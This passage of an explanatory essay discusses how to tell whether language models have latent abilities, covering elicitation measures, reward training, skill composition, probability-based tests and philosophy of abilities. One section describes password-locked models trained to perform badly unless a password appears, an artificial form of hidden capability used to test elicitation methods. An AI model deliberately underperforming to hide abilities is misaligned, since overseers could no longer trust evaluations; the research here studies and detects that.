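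Excess description length (EDL) is zero on average if the answers are coin flips, because each one takes 1 bit to encode during training and a new one would still take 1 bit afterward. This holds even if the model memorizes every flip, since memorizing them doesn't help it predict new ones.

Two invented quizzes, adapted from their toy models, show how this can distinguish elicitation from teaching. Every answer is one of eight letters, so a model that is guessing blindly needs 3 bits of information to learn an answer. In the first quiz, the model knows all the answers but doesn't know which of eight codes turns them into letters, and each code gives a different letter for the same answer. The 3 bits in the first answer therefore reveal the code. After that, the model gets every answer right and needs no more information.

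The other quiz is about 50 made-up animals, each randomly assigned to one of eight habitats. Each question asks about an animal picked at random, and the model has to see each animal once to learn where it lives. The chance that a particular animal hasn't come up in n questions is 0.98ⁿ, so the average EDL is 150 × (1 − 0.98ⁿ) − 3n × 0.98ⁿ.

| Questions | Code quiz: EDL in bits | Per question | Animal quiz: EDL in bits | Per question |
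|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.06 | 40.7 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 90.3 | 0.90 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.02 | 136.8 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 150.0 | 0.15 |

After ten questions, the model has absorbed about 3 bits in either quiz. But it answers everything correctly in the code quiz, while in the animal quiz a new answer still takes about 2.5 bits to encode. Elicitation produces a large improvement from few bits. The EDL per question falls from the start when the model only needs to learn the code, but rises at first when it has to learn the facts.

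Donoway and colleagues report these two patterns in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with several model families. In the most convincing test, they first taught a model multiplication. A task that had looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Because the researchers knew what the model had gained between the two measurements, they could check that EDL tracked it.

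They also suggest that a two-valued label can supply many bits about which rule applies, which is true only when the label is very unexpected. On average, a two-valued label supplies at most one bit, so with two letters instead of eight, the model would need at least three answers on average to identify the code.

EDL can't always distinguish elicitation from teaching. An inefficient training method can make the same task look more like teaching. A model learning a new answer format can improve rapidly at first, which looks like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. A low EDL means little unless the model also improves a lot, since coin flips also score zero. A model that knows half the animals would fall somewhere between the two patterns, with no obvious point at which elicitation becomes teaching. EDL also covers only training on example answers,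 so we can't yet use it to measure what the sail problem added.

### One token in twenty-five

To study what reward training adds, Zhang and colleagues changed the base model's responses as it wrote them. On their 120 AIME problems, reward training had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B from 10.0% to 19.3%. They tried to get the same improvement from the base model in other ways, and measured the fraction they recovered:

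recovery = (accuracy with the change − 10.0) / (19.3 − 10.0)

Power sampling, which favors responses with a higher overall probability under the base model, produced no consistent gain. It scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems it scored 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most probable next token did almost as well, at 13.3%. The larger Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with power sampling than without it.

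Even on the easier MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the improvement for the 4-billion-weight model, though Karan and Du had found that it came close to reward training on that test. This may be partly because ordinary sampling in the new experiments already used a fairly low temperature, and a low temperature had produced much of the improvement in the earlier experiments. On AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22% with power sampling, so it may have failed there partly because the sampler got stuck on long solutions, not because the model lacked better ones.

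The reward-trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem". When Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with "Alright", its accuracy rose to 13.2%, a recovery of 35%. The recovery figure is rough because the base model's accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs and the longer opening "Alright, I" gave only 11.6%. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that a good opening can bring out part of what reward training achieves but falls short on hard competition problems.

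Zhang and colleagues then ran both models side by side. At each step, each model named its most probable next token. If the two agreed, the base model continued sampling as usual. If they disagreed, the program used the reward-trained model's choice, and both models went on from there. This happened at only about 4% of tokens, but it had a large effect:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|
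| Base model alone | 10.0 | 0 |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35 |
| "Alright", then the base model's top choice at each disagreement | 14.7 | 51 |
| Reward-trained model's choice at each disagreement | 18.4 | 90.5 |
| Reward-trained model alone | 19.3 | 100 |

On MATH-500, borrowing tokens in this way recovered between 87% and 107% of the improvement in three pairs of models.

The average response with borrowed tokens was 6,217 tokens long, so the 4 percent that were borrowed came to about 250 tokens. None was the base model's first choice, so the base model must have given each one a probability of at most 1/2, or a surprisal of at least 1 bit. Together they supplied at least about 250 bits, compared with at most 8 from someone who picks the best of 256 complete answers. The borrowed tokens also affected what the base model wrote next, and its responses became nearly twice as long,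 about the same length as the reward-trained model's.

Most of the borrowed tokens look unimportant. In 38 correct responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, Zhang and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the changes were to ordinary words, often just a different phrasing. Other changes clearly mattered. In one response, after the base model had added two numbers, the borrowed word "Wait" led it to check for double-counting instead of moving on.

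Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule didn't work. When a program inserted it after formulas where the base model was about to start a new heading, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. In another version, all 282 responses that received the word six or more times were wrong, although the reward-trained model used it nearly six times per response on average. The word helps when there is something to check, and the rules couldn't identify such points.

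The base model's success with the borrowed tokens doesn't show that these decisions were within its own ability. Suppose a club chess player gets a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 and starts winning far more games. The player could legally have made those moves without help, and still has to play the rest of the game well, but we wouldn't conclude that the player had a grandmaster's judgement all along. Similarly, the base model could have written any of the borrowed tokens, and it made good use of them, but it usually didn't choose them itself.

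The comparison slightly understates the ability of the base model, which sometimes solves these problems without help. Zhang and colleagues also found that the base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where reward training changes its predictions most. So it has some information about where the difficult decisions are, but often makes the wrong one. Probably the base model can carry out most of the reasoning but lacks reliable judgement at certain points. That judgement is part of being good at mathematics, so it would be misleading to say that the base model already had the full ability and that training only brought it out.

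With 256 tries per problem, the two models combined solved 67.5% of problems, compared with about 61% for either one alone. Lucky guesses account for some of each score, but the result suggests that the trained model's choices remain useful within the base model's more varied writing. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove reward training created new lines of reasoning. Testing that requires tasks where researchers know what the model could do before that training.

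### Building new skills from old ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, made up 25 operations on strings of characters and gave them meaningless names. func_16 removes any character that repeats the one before it, and func_15 puts each character in angled quotation marks. Applied in that order, they turn "aab" into "ab" and then "«a»«b»". They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to carry out each operation from its name alone. They then used reward training, showing the model only the names and telling it only whether its final answer was right.

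Rewarding the model for single operations made it about 90% accurate on those, but its accuracy stayed near zero when it had to apply three or more in a row. Rewarding it for pairs raised its accuracy on sequences of three, which it had never practiced, from about 5% to 30%, and on sequences of four from 1% to 15%. The operations in these tests were also different from those in the rewarded pairs.

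The researchers also trained the model to imitate correct solutions for the same pairs. This raised its accuracy on three operations by less than one percentage point, so seeing combined operations was not enough. After reward training, the model rarely ignored part of a sequence, and most of its remaining errors came from single operations. Yuan and colleagues argue that other studies missed this kind of learning because they tested models on problems the base model could already solve given many tries, which left little for reward training to add.

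But Llama had surely seen plenty of nested functions in computer code. It may already have known how to combine operations in general, and reward training may have led it to apply this knowledge to unfamiliar names. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) raised this objection in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* and avoided it by training a small model from scratch on text they had generated themselves.

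The pretraining text consisted of strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. With the rules dff → b, ae → c and bc → a, a model can reduce "dffae" to "a" in three steps: "bae", "bc", "a". The text contained only single steps like these. The researchers then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, going one step at a time would exceed that limit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" directly.

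Before reward training, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems, even with 1,024 tries at each. Afterward, it could solve problems of that difficulty within 16 tries. The researchers knew all the rules, so they could check every step. The model first got better at single steps, then began to combine them, and later reused the combinations on other problems. Training the model to imitate its own successful solutions was less effective, because these often contained invalid steps that happened to lead to the right answer.

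This is good evidence that reward training can do more than make existing solutions more frequent. A large number of samples contained no complete solution to these problems, and nobody showed the model a shortcut. Still, "unsolvable" would be too strong, since the base model might have solved some of the problems one step at a time with more space. Training gave it a shorter method, much as a mathematician who has proved a lemma can cite it without repeating the proof.

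The pretraining text still mattered. Models learned shortcuts readily if it showed several reductions in a row, but did much worse if it contained as many reductions with fewer in sequence. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies ingredients and reward training turns them into procedures.

They found something similar when Qwen3-4B, a much larger model, simplified logic circuits. They taught it to remove one component at a time and then rewarded correct final answers. With 16 tries, the rewarded model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four levels of difficulty. All of these circuits were too long for the step-by-step method, and the starting model rarely solved any of them, even with 1,024 tries. The rewarded model also correctly replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with "X", a simplification it had never seen, on 7 of 9 circuits.

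Reward training doesn't always lead models to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025), which introduces a set of mathematics tests, reports that after reward training models often scored above 69% on separate skills but in almost all cases failed problems that required both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. The failure to combine skills conflicts less than it seems to with findings that models can learn to do so, because the training included no problems that required both skills at once. Yuan and colleagues also found almost no benefit from rewarding single skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) draws a similar conclusion and reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

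*Select and Improve* (2026), which tested chains of calculations, reports a result that is harder to reconcile. Reward training on chains of three to five parts worked if the model had first seen some worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the training brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately. The results may differ because Llama could already combine Yuan and colleagues' operations occasionally, as its 5% accuracy on three of them suggests, so it had some successes to build on.

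*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) shows how much those early successes matter to reward training, which can strengthen a rare success but has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds. On sequences of four string operations, a model warmed up on worked combinations scored about 40%, and reward training raised this to about 50%. A model that went straight to reward training never reached 3%, despite having twice as much training text.

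Once a model has begun to combine skills, it can carry that ability over to other problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Reward training helped models solve puzzles with more numbers than they had practiced on and find solutions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult. Yuan and colleagues found that practice in combining string operations also helped with Countdown, if the model already knew the basic steps of the game.

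So a base model can have every component of a skill without having the skill. Calling the skill in these experiments latent from the start would stretch the term to cover anything someone could build from what the model knows. The sail problem is different, because the base model already did most of what the problem required and training mainly made it more consistent.

### Abilities known to be there

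Elicitation can also fail to bring out a competence that a model has. Researchers usually can't tell how often this happens, because they don't know what they have missed. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) notes that people know of only a few natural cases, so it creates artificial ones by training models to do a task well if the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise. It then tests whether further training can recover the ability without the password.

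A few good demonstrations were often enough to bring out the ability, while reward training was somewhat less reliable. Because the researchers knew that the model already had the ability, they could be fairly confident that the demonstrations had not taught it.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used a new kind of model whose hidden abilities were harder to recover. Prompting still worked on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on a programming task. Someone who relied on prompting alone would have concluded that the model couldn't write those programs.

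Unlike these models, a base model that answers a worksheet question with another question was not trained to fail, so its abilities may be easier to bring out. But the results confirm that even a careful search for prompts can miss an ability, so light training is a useful second test. If training on a few demonstrations also fails to bring out the ability, the evidence that the model lacks it is stronger, though still not conclusive.

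### Networks that have learned nothing

At the other extreme, slight training can seem to bring out an ability in a network that has never learned anything. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. It passes these lists through a series of layers and then converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, left the layers in the middle at their random starting values and trained only the conversions at either end. These are the accuracies on four tasks, in percent, for networks whose lists were 1,024 or 16 numbers long:

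| Task | Random layers, 1,024 | Random layers, 16 | Fully trained, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and taking the remainder after division by 199 | 100 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Finding a value given earlier in the text | 100 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100 | 87.3 | 100 |

Zhong and Andreas conclude that some abilities are present in these networks before training, and that the right encoding of the input gives access to them. The wide networks also solved remainder problems they hadn't trained on, so they can't simply have stored the answers. They were much worse at tasks that require storage. A network with random layers memorized 4.5% of a set of arbitrary number associations, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained one. After training on children's stories, they produced a mostly grammatical but nonsensical story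 about a boy named Max who hurt his knee and was proud of his tower.

However, the encoding may contain much of the method. In the remainder task, training arranged the numbers in a circle, like hours on a clock, which turns addition into rotation and is a large part of the solution. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output end, accuracy on new remainder problems was 0.4%, about the same as random guessing. A wide random network contains so many different calculations that a suitable encoding can often pick out a useful one.

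The amount of training also differs greatly from the earlier cases in this section. Training for the remainder task adjusted about 400,000 weights at the two ends of the network. In a pretrained language model, changing 100 weights or fewer was sometimes enough to close half the gap on a much richer task. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the numbers of weights suggest that "slight training" covers both finding an ability and building most of one.

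Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, take this to its limit by removing the training altogether. They prove that a very simple network with random weights can approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions if it gets the right prompt. The prompt is a series of lists of numbers, not words, and it makes the network calculate a weighted average:

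estimate at x = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²)

Each yᵢ is a known value of the function at a point xᵢ. Points near x get more weight, and h sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The estimate becomes more accurate with more points in the prompt.

Being able to do a task should mean more than that some prompt produces the right output, because by that standard this random network could do almost any task of this kind. The network only averages values of the function that the prompter supplies, so writing the prompt requires already knowing a good deal about the function. By contrast, "Okay" helps a base model with hundreds of problems without containing the answer to any of them.

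## Measuring competence without relying on a written answer

With prompting, sampling and light training, researchers judge a model by the text it writes. But they can also directly read the probability a base model assigns to any possible continuation, including those it almost never writes. This lets them test a model much as psychologists test infants, who can't yet answer questions.

### Competence and performance

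In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence, which is what speakers know about their language, and performance, which is what they do with it. English speakers occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday", although they know the past tense of "swim". They also get lost in sentences with too many nested clauses, because they run out of working memory. Someone who speaks only English, by contrast, can't follow Mandarin because they don't know the language.

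Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish competence from performance in machines, as psychologists already do in infants. Babies have poor motor control, so they drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. They reveal their knowledge by staring longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface.

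Some image classifiers have to choose from a fixed list of labels, which can make their answers look like bizarre mistakes. They label certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", for example, because they can't answer "black and white bars". When people had to choose from such a list, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

Critics have also used Chomsky's distinction to argue against language models. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) describes a common assumption that these models capture only how people use language, not the competence behind it. He considers it premature to dismiss them on this basis.

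### Two continuations

Take the opening "The keys to the cabinet". The next word could be "are" but not "is", because the subject is "keys". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get this wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a base model gives "are" a probability of 0.03 and "is" a probability of 0.01. The comparison is:

log₂(P("are" | opening) / P("is" | opening)) = log₂(0.03 / 0.01) ≈ 1.6 bits

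The result is positive, so the model passes. Sampling could easily miss this preference, since the model would write one of the two words only 4% of the time. A model that always favored "are" would also pass, so a fair test needs a matching item such as "The key to the cabinets", where "is" is correct.

One way to test a model is to quote the opening of a sentence and ask which word is most likely to come next. The model then has to understand the question as well as the grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared this method with measuring the model's probabilities directly. It tested six models, only one of which was a plain base model. One test used 395 pairs of sentences that differed in plausibility, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Another used 735 pairs that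 differed in grammar, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

The direct method tested whether the model gave the better sentence or word a higher probability. One of the prompted versions showed the model both sentences, asked which was better English, and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Neither method used sampled text, so bad luck in sampling can't explain the difference between their results. The direct method nearly always scored highest, and the less a prompt resembled ordinary text prediction, the less its results agreed with the direct ones.

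One clear exception was in Mandarin, where a GPT-3.5 model scored 60% on one set of sentence pairs with the direct method and 80% when asked. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may need to see some Chinese before it can judge a Chinese sentence. Reading the probabilities can therefore also underestimate a model.

Hu and Levy propose that a language model's competence, if it has one, lies in the probabilities it gives to sentences, and that its responses to prompts are performance. The linguist Roni Katzir argues that models have no gap between competence and performance, because their behavior directly reflects their competence and extra time doesn't help them. The claim about extra time has not held up well, since Olmo-3-7B solved far more problems when a cue led it to write out its working. But Katzir has a point, because the same weights produce both the sentence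 probabilities and the responses to prompts. If a model can't understand a question about grammar, that is also a fact about what it can do, though the inability may have nothing to do with grammar.

### Questions that are harder for small models

Developmental psychologists use the term "task demands" for the extra difficulties that a test adds. For instance, an arithmetic test made up of word problems also requires reading. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) used 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion weights to test whether such demands hurt weaker models more.

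For grammar and word prediction, the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned directly with its answers to a question. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared the model's choice from a set of given answers with the answer it produced itself. In one trick question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

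Hu and Frank measured the gap between methods mostly in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time with one method and 60% with the other has odds of 9 and 1.5, a sixfold difference. The gap tended to shrink as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for number patterns (p = 0.009) and word prediction (p = 0.005), only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046), and not significant for trick questions. One family of models, Pythia, mostly didn't show it. Hu and Frank also tested OLMo 7B on number patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training, and the less demanding methods revealed both abilities earlier.

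The grammar test is better evidence of hidden competence than the two reasoning tests, because a model that guessed would score 50% with either method. The Pythia and OLMo models scored close to 50% when asked which sentence was more grammatical, so someone who only asked them might have concluded that they knew no English grammar. In the reasoning tests, a model that guessed would sometimes choose the right answer from a list but hardly ever produce it. A gap between the two methods could therefore appear in a model with no competence, and could shrink in larger models just because they produce more right answers.

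The trick questions also show how a forced choice can overstate a model's competence. The small models gave the correct answer slightly more probability than the tempting one, but they gave much more to other, stranger answers. The test compared only the correct and tempting answers, so it counted a small difference between two unlikely answers as a success.

### What Maxi thinks

Since the 1980s, psychologists have used stories to test whether children understand that someone can have a false belief. In one, a boy called Maxi leaves some chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a green one. The child is then asked where Maxi will look for it.

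Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models on 12 such stories, each in 16 versions. In half the versions the character sees the object being moved, so the belief is true. Each version ends with either "X thinks the book is in the" or "X goes to get the book from the", and they compared the probabilities of the old and new locations as the next words. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) uses essentially the same measure, log₂(P(start) / P(end)), which should be positive when the character did not see the move.

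The models included four base versions of OLMo 2, and the researchers checked that the stories were not in its training data. These are the percentages of cases in which each one favored the old location, calculated from its accuracy:

| Model | "Thinks", missed the move | "Thinks", saw the move | "Goes to get", missed the move | "Goes to get", saw the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 29 | 25 | 25 | 23 |
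| 7 billion | 56 | 31 | 4 | 0 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 81 | 54 | 10 |
| 32 billion | 98 | 65 | 83 | 25 |
| Correct answers | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A test using only "thinks" and false beliefs would have found the 13-billion-weight model 94% accurate, compared with 83% for people on the false-belief stories. But the model also favored the old location in 81% of cases where the character had watched the move, so most of its success probably came from the word "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that writers tend to use "thinks" when a belief may be wrong and "knows" when it is right. A model that has learned this pattern will predict a mistaken belief whenever it sees "thinks".

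The columns for "goes to get" are more informative. The smallest model's answers hardly depended on what the character had seen. The largest model favored the old location 83% of the time when the character missed the move and 25% when the character saw it, so it seems to use this information, though not reliably. With the direct method, the model didn't have to answer a question, but changing one verb could still change its apparent competence from excellent to poor.

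A model could also pass such tests without any special capacity for thinking about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside two chat models and found attention heads that track whether a representation, such as a belief or a photograph, differs from the current state of the world. The researchers leave open whether the models also have a mechanism specific to beliefs.

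### Small blue circles

If a competence can exist before ordinary prompts bring it out, researchers should be able to observe this during training. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, did so with image generators instead of language models. They trained small networks on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, using numbers for size and color as prompts. At many points in training, the researchers prompted the networks for a small blue circle, which the networks had never seen.

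With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles reliably after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. The researchers then exaggerated the color in the prompt, for example by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). They also tried adding the component for "blue" to the network's internal state. Each method worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

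Neither method worked much before that point in training. This matters because we could learn nothing about a network's training from a method that could force the right picture out of any network, just as we learn nothing from prompts that make a random network approximate almost any function. Park and colleagues also put the prompt-handling part of the finished network into earlier versions, which began to produce small blue circles at about the same point in training as with the other two methods. So the later training probably taught the network mainly to connect the prompt with something it could already draw.

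In a more realistic test on photographs of celebrities, a network still could not draw women with hats on request after two million training steps, but it drew them when the researchers adjusted its internal state. The researchers had to know which concept to strengthen, and most of their evidence comes from pictures of simple shapes. They hypothesize that generative models in general have such hidden capabilities.

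### Excuses for people and for models

A student who knows the material can still fail an exam because of nerves, so poor performance doesn't prove a lack of competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that researchers show an anthropocentric bias by using the distinction between competence and performance to explain away models' successes, but hardly ever their failures. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* makes the related argument that critics compare machines with an inflated picture of human competence.

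An earlier study found that people chose the right verb form in deeply nested sentences more often than language models did. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more nesting than people had faced. The models may have learned something from the examples, but people may also have learned from their practice.

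Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a competence because a model doesn't work the way people do. A network that can add any two numbers is competent at addition even if it uses an algorithm that no person would. By the same reasoning, a general mechanism for detecting mismatches could be a valid way to understand false beliefs, provided it worked across all versions of the story.

They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. This avoids the question of whether a model "knows" anything, but it lets anyone blame a failure on conditions that weren't ideal. If every failure counts as a performance error, no result could show that a model lacks the competence, and the claim that it has it is empty. Gwern's point that failed prompts can't prove a lack of knowledge makes this excuse especially tempting.

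A dispute about analogy puzzles shows how hard it can be to tell whether a reason given for a model's failure is an explanation or an excuse. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched people on puzzles in which one string of letters changes into another and the solver has to change a third string in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the order of the alphabet and found that the models did worse. They took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without tools.

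Millière and Rathkopf argue that a genuine obstacle of this kind must make performance worse and be conceptually independent of the competence being tested. Having to answer "1" or "2" meets both conditions in a test of grammar, but not in a test of following instructions. Counting is harder to classify, because people also need to keep track of positions to solve the shuffled puzzles.

A third necessary condition is that removing the obstacle without supplying the answer should improve performance. If it doesn't, that should count as evidence against the competence. Firestone gives an example. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to talk, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky sign language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack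 the competence for language.

Firestone gives a similar example for machines, in which other researchers trained nine image networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same. All nine did little or no better than chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still close to chance after a million. The networks chose between the same two answers as people did, so a restrictive list of labels couldn't explain the failure. Some other test might still reveal the ability, but few explanations remain other than that the networks lack it.

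Claims that a competence is present can also be tested by looking inside the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained only on lists of Othello moves. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal state, and when they edited that position, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. The network could have failed this test, for instance by ignoring the edit. Such evidence is still rare for most abilities, partly because it requires access to the weights.

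### What the experimenter still supplies

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two continuations removes much of what a prompter usually contributes. In the basic version, the model gets no instructions, worked examples or cue, and nobody picks the best of several outputs. But someone still decides what to test, writes both continuations and knows which is right.

Offering two continuations narrows the choice. In the invented example, "are" and "is" had a combined probability of 4%, so ruling out every other word supplied log₂(1/0.04), or about 4.6 bits. But the experimenter doesn't reveal which of the two is right. Guessing would get about half of the 735 grammar pairs right, so a much higher score would have to come from what the model learned in training.

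How competent a model looks also depends on how plausible the wrong option is. Few models would choose an option in which an archer releases an interview. In another team's study, models were worse at choosing an answer than at producing one, and Hu and Frank suspect this was because the team had deliberately included wrong answers that were hard to reject.

The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting outsiders look up the probabilities of tokens of their choice in one of its models.

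Even with full access, the method works best when the right answer is short and already known. To test mathematical ability, an experimenter could write a valid proof and a flawed one and see which the model assigns a higher probability. A higher probability for the valid proof would suggest that the model can tell them apart, but not that it could have found the proof itself.

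## When an undrawn competence counts as an ability

Olmo-3-7B solved 42% of a set of competition problems when it began its own answers, and 78% when the answers began with a blank line and "Okay". Two people could accept both figures and still disagree about whether the model could solve the extra problems before anyone found the cue, because they disagree about what it takes to be able to do something. Philosophers have argued about that since at least Hume, often because they wanted to know whether people are ever able to act differently from how they do.

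### A missing piano

A disposition, such as fragility or solubility, concerns what a thing would do in certain conditions. A glass can be fragile for a century without breaking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions, nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have its dispositions. So we can't deny that a competence exists just because nobody has yet seen it at work.

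People who can swim keep that ability when they get out of the pool. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) reserves the word "ability" for powers that connect an agent with an action. By that standard, a base model has abilities only if it is an agent, which is doubtful. But people also say that a warmer atmosphere is able to hold more moisture, and the question about latent capability makes sense in this looser usage too.

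Philosophers say that a trained pianist on a plane has the general ability to play the piano but lacks the specific ability, because there is no piano on board. Specific abilities can come in degrees. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, imagines two equally good pianists, one of whom is shaky from too much coffee. The shaky pianist can still play a difficult piece here and now, but not as well as the other.

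A base model can lack a specific ability partway through an answer. When researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of Olmo's third paragraph or later, the word no longer helped, although the same weights could often solve the problem from a fresh start. Questions about latent capability concern the general ability, so one bad start doesn't settle whether the model has it. The difficulty is deciding whether a model without the right prompt is more like a pianist without a piano, who still has the general ability, or like someone who has never had piano lessons and so lacks it.

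### What someone would do if they tried

According to the simple conditional analysis, S can do X if and only if S would do X if S tried to. This gives the right result for many everyday cases. Most people would succeed if they tried to cross a room and fail if they tried to jump over a house.

But a good golfer sometimes misses an easy putt. Trying didn't lead to success, yet the golfer surely has the ability to make putts like that one. A swimmer with a cramp and a singer with a sore throat may also try and fail while keeping their abilities. Philosophers call the cramp a mask, meaning something that blocks a disposition or ability without removing it. In the standard example, a crystal glass stuffed with styrofoam wouldn't break if struck, but it is still fragile.

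An obvious repair is to say that S would do X if S tried and nothing interfered. Jaster objects that endlessly many things might interfere, and that ruling them all out at once makes the analysis trivial, since anyone would do anything if nothing prevented it. The claim that a model could solve a problem "with the right prompt" has the same problem. If the right prompt is just whichever one leads to the solution, the claim is true of every model and every problem.

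The analysis can also credit people with abilities they lack. The philosopher Keith Lehrer described someone with a pathological aversion to red candy, perhaps because it looks like drops of blood. This person would take a piece if they chose to, but they can't bring themselves to choose it. Jaster prefers the example of a coma patient. The patient would raise an arm if they intended to, because a patient who could form that intention would no longer be in a coma.

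In another kind of counterexample, the test changes the property it is meant to detect. Suppose a glass would turn to steel just before anything struck it. It is fragile now, but the test would remove the fragility. In the reverse case, a steel cup would turn to glass when someone went to strike it. The cup would break, but it isn't fragile now. Light training carries this risk as a test for latent capability because, unlike a prompt, it changes the weights that the researchers want to learn about.

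Philosophers known as new dispositionalists have tried to avoid these problems by defining an ability to do X directly as a disposition to do X when trying to. This deals with the golfer, because a mask leaves the disposition in place. But Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that some of the old problems return, and philosophers disagree about whether the new definition gives the right answer about the candy.

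### Succeeding often enough

Jaster's own proposal, the success view, replaces the single "would" with a proportion:

modal success rate = (relevant situations in which S intends to do X and does it) / (relevant situations in which S intends to do X)

S has the ability if this rate is high enough. "Modal" means that the count includes situations that could have happened, not only those that did. The golfer missed today but would sink the putt in most similar situations. A hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime would miss in nearly all similar situations, and so lacks the ability despite that success. The rate required depends on the context, much as the height that counts as tall is different for toddlers and basketball players.

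Jaster distinguishes this rate from a track record, which is only evidence for it. A track record is usually all we have for people, since nobody can send the golfer back to the same moment a thousand times. Researchers can come close to doing this with a language model by sampling repeatedly from the same weights and prompt. The average success over many samples is therefore a fairly direct measurement of the rate for situations with that prompt.

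However, it doesn't specify which prompts to include. Someone has to decide which situations are relevant before we can call either 42% or 78% Olmo's success rate.

A child who hasn't learned to read would read street signs after a few years at school, but the success view doesn't count those situations, because Jaster holds the child's amount of training constant. For a language model, that suggests holding the weights constant. Then a cue can reveal an ability, while a success after heavy training shows only what the model could become. But a long prompt can convey as much as a lesson without changing any weights, so holding the weights constant is not enough.

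The view also covers things people do without intending to, such as smelling smoke or reading a sign they happen to glance at. For these cases, Jaster replaces the intention with a trigger, a condition in which doing X counts as a success. If we extend this to language models, we don't have to decide whether they have intentions. A bare worksheet question is a poor trigger for solving it, so a base model's habit of responding to one with another question shouldn't lower its success rate.

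### "Trying" in a language model

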